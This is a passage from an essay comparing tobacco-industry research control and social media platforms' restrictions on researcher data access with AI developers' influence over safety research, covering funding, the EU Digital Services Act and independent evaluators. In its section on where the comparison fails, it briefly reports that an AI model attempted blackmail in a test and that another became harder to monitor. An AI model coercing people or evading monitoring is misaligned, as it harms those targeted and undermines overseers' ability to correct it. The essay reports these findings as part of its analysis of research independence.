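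Most Americans eventually learned the truth despite the campaign. In January 1954, 41% told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92%. The Surgeon General's report, which drew on research the companies could not control, probably did much to change people's minds. These polls can't show how much sooner people would have accepted the link without the campaign, but even a short delay matters when a product kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

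### How the arrangement ended

The Council for Tobacco Research closed under a 1998 settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 states. In 2006, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* prohibited the companies from recreating the council's "form or function". The order also required them to publish their internal documents online, which gave outsiders a permanent record to study.

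Companies could withhold trade secrets, but had to list each withheld document in a searchable index. They also had to review their secrecy claims every three years, because many secrets lose their commercial value over time. AI developers could accept the same conditions when they redact evaluators' reports. Readers would then know how much was missing, and some of it would eventually become public.

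The Justice Department wanted the companies to give up $280 billion in past revenue, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only measures against future violations. The final order came 52 years after the "Frank Statement". The 1998 settlement had already cost the companies billions, but the executives who made the original promise could not have expected to pay for breaking it.

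### Platforms promise access to data

People who study disinformation or the effects of social media on teenagers need records that only the platforms have. In October 2018, Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. They promised to support independent research, including by sharing data, and not to discourage good-faith research on their platforms.

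In 2020, the European Commission reviewed the code's first year and found that companies still provided data only occasionally and as they saw fit. National media regulators that monitored the code complained that they could not check many of the companies' claims without the underlying data.

Researchers could not even be sure that the data they received were complete. In 2018, Facebook promised to give academics a large dataset on the links its users shared, and it delivered the main version in 2020. In 2021, an Italian researcher noticed that the figures did not match those in another Facebook publication. The company then admitted that it had accidentally left out about half of its American users. By then, academics had spent months or years working with the data.

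In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order required it to act against such data collection. The FTC replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

Companies signed a stronger code in June 2022, which promised automated access to public data. Twitter signed it, but after Elon Musk bought the company, it ended free research access in 2023 and left the code that May. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin group that studies elections, counted that the large platforms cut their commitments by almost a third when the EU prepared to make the code part of its binding rules in 2025. Some companies evidently preferred to promise less once auditors would check whether they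 kept their commitments.

### The end of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle tracked which public posts on Facebook and Instagram attracted the most reactions. Facebook bought it in 2016 and gave researchers and journalists free access. In 2020, a New York Times reporter used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links on Facebook, and right-wing American commentators often dominated those lists. Facebook executives objected that reactions did not reliably show what most users saw, and in 2021 the company broke up the team that ran the tool.

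Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, although many research and civil society groups had asked it to wait. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, offers some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how often people viewed a post. But it is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms. Meta may have thought the new tool was better, but the people who relied on CrowdTangle had no way to keep it.

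Access can also come with conditions on publication. When TikTok opened its research service in 2023, its terms required researchers to send the company their papers 30 days before publishing them. For a large study of the 2020 American election, Meta gave up any right to veto its academic partners' findings, but its own staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

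The issue arose again in August 2026, when Meta agreed to new protections for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement, subject to court approval. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. If a platform controls the data, it can introduce the time limits it promised without outsiders being able to tell whether teenagers are better off.

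### A legal right to data

The EU has replaced part of this voluntary system with law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access to data from very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain the difference:

- Under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, researchers apply to the platform for data that anyone can already see on it, such as public posts.
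- Under Article 40(4), fully in effect since October 2025, researchers apply to a national regulator, which can order the platform to provide non-public data.

Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children.

Researchers' right to public data has begun to work, but only after a legal fight. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, accepted 4.7% of researchers' requests. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) notes that €40 million of the fine was for failing to give researchers access.

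In its reasoning, the Commission treats making researchers wait more than two months as an illegal delay by the platform, according to Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act*. Eligible researchers may also collect public data automatically without asking the platform, so they have a way to check whether the data it supplies are complete.

Researchers can also enforce the right themselves. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access until the end of June to study risks around the Hungarian election. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues note that the new ruling confirms researchers can bring such cases in their own countries.

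Access to non-public data has moved more slowly. Most large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most requests. It had not yet ordered any company to provide data when the law firm Matheson described the process in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, some time after February 2026. Platforms can ask for changes to a request, and disputes can go to mediation.

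A legal right also doesn't guarantee good data. Stravato Emes cites studies that found the platforms' research tools omitted about half of the content shown in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete posts that the platforms later remove, which makes studies harder to repeat.

### Three warning signs

Tobacco companies and platforms controlled research in similar ways, and AI developers have some of the same powers.

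| Warning sign | Tobacco | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can withdraw its support | Companies financed the research committee | Twitter ended free access, and Meta closed CrowdTangle | Developers employ many safety researchers and give others free use of models |
| The company decides which data to release | R.J. Reynolds left data on carcinogens unpublished | X rejected most requests | OpenAI at first gave outside investigators incomplete records |
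| The company influences what researchers study or publish | Lawyers told scientists which research to do | TikTok demanded papers in advance | Developers can redact evaluators' reports |

These powers matter because outsiders cannot easily tell when a company is acting in bad faith, though the powers don't prove that it is.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is that AI developers have published findings that harm their own reputations. Anthropic disclosed that its model attempted blackmail in a test, and OpenAI reported that its flagship model had become harder to monitor. R.J. Reynolds, by contrast, kept its data on carcinogens secret. The heads of leading AI companies also say publicly that their technology could be extremely dangerous, whereas cigarette companies denied for decades that their products were dangerous.

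AI developers can also profit from solving some of their safety problems. No research could make an ordinary cigarette safe, and tobacco companies that studied the danger risked producing evidence for plaintiffs.

But outsiders learned what the tobacco companies had concealed only when whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed internal documents, in some cases forty years later. Meta's internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls became public in 2021 because an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it. AI developers don't hide everything, since they publish some findings, but outsiders can't tell from those findings how much the developers withhold.

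AI companies could also distort public knowledge without hiding anything. They might fund good research on problems they expect to solve, such as jailbreaks, but little on whether to build more powerful systems. Even if every paper were correct and no executive meant to deceive anyone, the public might get a misleading picture of which risks matter most, much as it did from the research on heredity and nutrition. This differs from safetywashing because the research could make models safer.

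### Who pays AI safety researchers

No public register lists who funds AI safety research, so nobody can say exactly how much of it depends on AI companies. The known examples suggest the dependence is substantial.

Many leading researchers work for AI companies, and a company can dissolve their team, as OpenAI did in 2024 with the group it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Companies also fund outside researchers. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started with more than $10 million from the Forum's members and several philanthropists.

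University researchers often take company money as well. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. It looks at computer scientists at four leading North American universities and finds that, among AI researchers with traceable funding, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The study is now five years old and covers AI research in general, so it is only a rough guide to safety research today.

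Some evaluators try to limit their dependence on AI companies. METR says it does not accept payment from them for its evaluations, but it uses free access to their models and free computing power. Its budget is therefore better protected than its access, which still worried the investigators of the Hugging Face attack when they wrote their report.

Philanthropy is not entirely separate from the industry either. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety research, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. They may be willing to fund work that damages the company, and Tallinn has supported calls to slow AI development. But a researcher who depends on one of them can't be sure how that donor would react to a finding that hurts Anthropic, and that uncertainty alone may make the researcher cautious.

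### Company money without company control

Industry-funded research can be trustworthy if the industry doesn't choose the questions or control the results. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines, but its sponsors do not select its studies or approve its reports. When industry groups attacked two influential studies that linked air pollution to early deaths, the institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data. In 2000 it reported that the original findings held up, though its industrial sponsors probably hoped for a different result.

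AI safety research has a partial equivalent in the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to it in 2026, but the institute runs project selection. The government's involvement makes it harder for a company to punish a researcher for an unwelcome result, although OpenAI could still decline to contribute again. A compulsory levy on developers would remove that power.

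Money alone would not give researchers access to models and data. European law may now help with part of this problem. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a set of conference notes by Bruns (2026), reports that the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Researchers should then be able to use Article 40 of the Act to request data from OpenAI about risks such as the chatbot's effects on elections or children. But the law was written for products with millions of users, so it is unlikely to give researchers much access to models that OpenAI is still training or uses only internally.
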